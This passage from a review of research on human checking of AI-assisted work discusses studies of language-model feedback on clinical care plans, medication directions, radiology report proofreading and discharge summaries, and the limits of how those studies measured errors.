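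The clinicians were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad, and that ability is the main reason to have a person make the final decision. Penda's coaching may not have helped with this, because it tracked how many red alerts clinicians left unresolved, and a clinician could improve that number by following bad advice as well as good. A better measure would use a sample of alerts that experts had already judged, and reward clinicians for rejecting the incorrect ones.

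### When reviewers have also met the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes reflect better decisions. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Nobody used the health workers' plans for treatment, so the study could not measure effects on patients' health.

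The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

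Academic doctors who had not met the patients reviewed the plans for 59 of them, and by their assessments the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points. By the assessments of the physicians who had treated the same 59 patients, the fall was about four points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because their plans had serious errors or had changed a lot, so the figures don't apply to all patients, but they do show how differently the two groups judged the same cases.

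One explanation is that the model had only the health worker's note. It could make a plan fit the note better, and a reviewer with the same note would approve, while a physician who had examined the patient knew that the note was incomplete. Another explanation is that the academic doctors, who had more training, were right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, and these doctors may have better appreciated the long-term benefit of treating it.

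The result weakens the evidence from Kenya, where the raters in both trials also relied on notes. Some of the improvement they saw was probably only in the notes. The result also suggests that researchers studying AI-written documents should have someone who was present at the consultation judge at least some of the drafts.

### Prescriptions and radiology reports

Amazon Pharmacy has tested a system that drafts and checks medication directions (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*). The system turns a prescriber's instructions into directions a patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A technician can edit the draft, and the software flags differences between the technician's version and the prescription. A pharmacist then reviews the result. If the draft conflicts with a medicines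 database or lacks a detail such as the frequency, the software suggests nothing and the technician writes the directions.

Near misses, which are errors that the pharmacist catches before they reach the patient, fell by 33% during the live test. A fall usually means that fewer errors reached the pharmacist, but the count would also fall if pharmacists trusted the drafts and caught fewer errors. Comparing a sample of approved directions with the original prescriptions would distinguish these explanations. The result doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm. Amazon employed most of the researchers.

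*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a prospective crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician together found more medication errors than either did alone.

Radiology reports are well suited to testing proofreading software because they are short and often contain slips such as "left" for "right". In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model called Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Senior radiologists had already reviewed the reports as part of their normal work, but 4.6% still contained a text error. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct.

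A simple checker did much worse in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, with a precision of 6.3% on 1,000 American reports. Adding a second model to remove false alarms and another step to extract the relevant text raised this to 15.9%, so about five in six flags were still wrong. Precision falls when errors are rare, but this explains only part of the gap. If 1.3% of the Chinese reports had contained errors, roughly the rate the checker detected in the American reports, Qwen3's precision would still have been about 70%. The models and the definitions of an error also differed.

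Both studies used old reports, so no radiologist could respond to a flag before a report went out. A small live pilot shows that the software can also add errors. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists tried language models in their daily work. Of the 18 who used one to correct or improve a report's content, at least two saw critical errors in its output. None reported critical errors when using a model only to correct language. The pilot had no comparison group, and there seems to be no published controlled trial of radiology proofreading in live use.

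### AI-written notes, court filings and financial letters

The most relevant trial for ambient scribes, which does not seem to have been published, would randomly assign doctors to receive AI drafts with or without an automated check, then compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial by researchers in Kyoto, in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Editing a summary took about a minute less on average, but chance could explain the difference. Agweyu and colleagues report that the edited documents were of higher quality than those written from scratch and about as accurate. Because the records were simulated, the trial does not show whether doctors would check as carefully on a busy ward.

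Studies of drafts in everyday use can at least show which errors an automated check would have to catch. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* analysed 19 hallucinations in summaries at a Japanese hospital. Twelve presented outdated or otherwise misplaced information as current, such as an early measurement of how much help a patient needed. A check that looks for supporting text in the record without comparing dates could miss these errors.

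A law firm could test a citation checker by running it on a random half of its briefs before the usual review, then having someone verify every citation in the final versions of all the briefs. It is unclear whether any firm or court has run such a trial.

A broker could test an AI checker on client letters by comparing the final letters with clients' files. Showing that the checker saved clients money would take much longer, since a bad recommendation may look harmless until the market falls.
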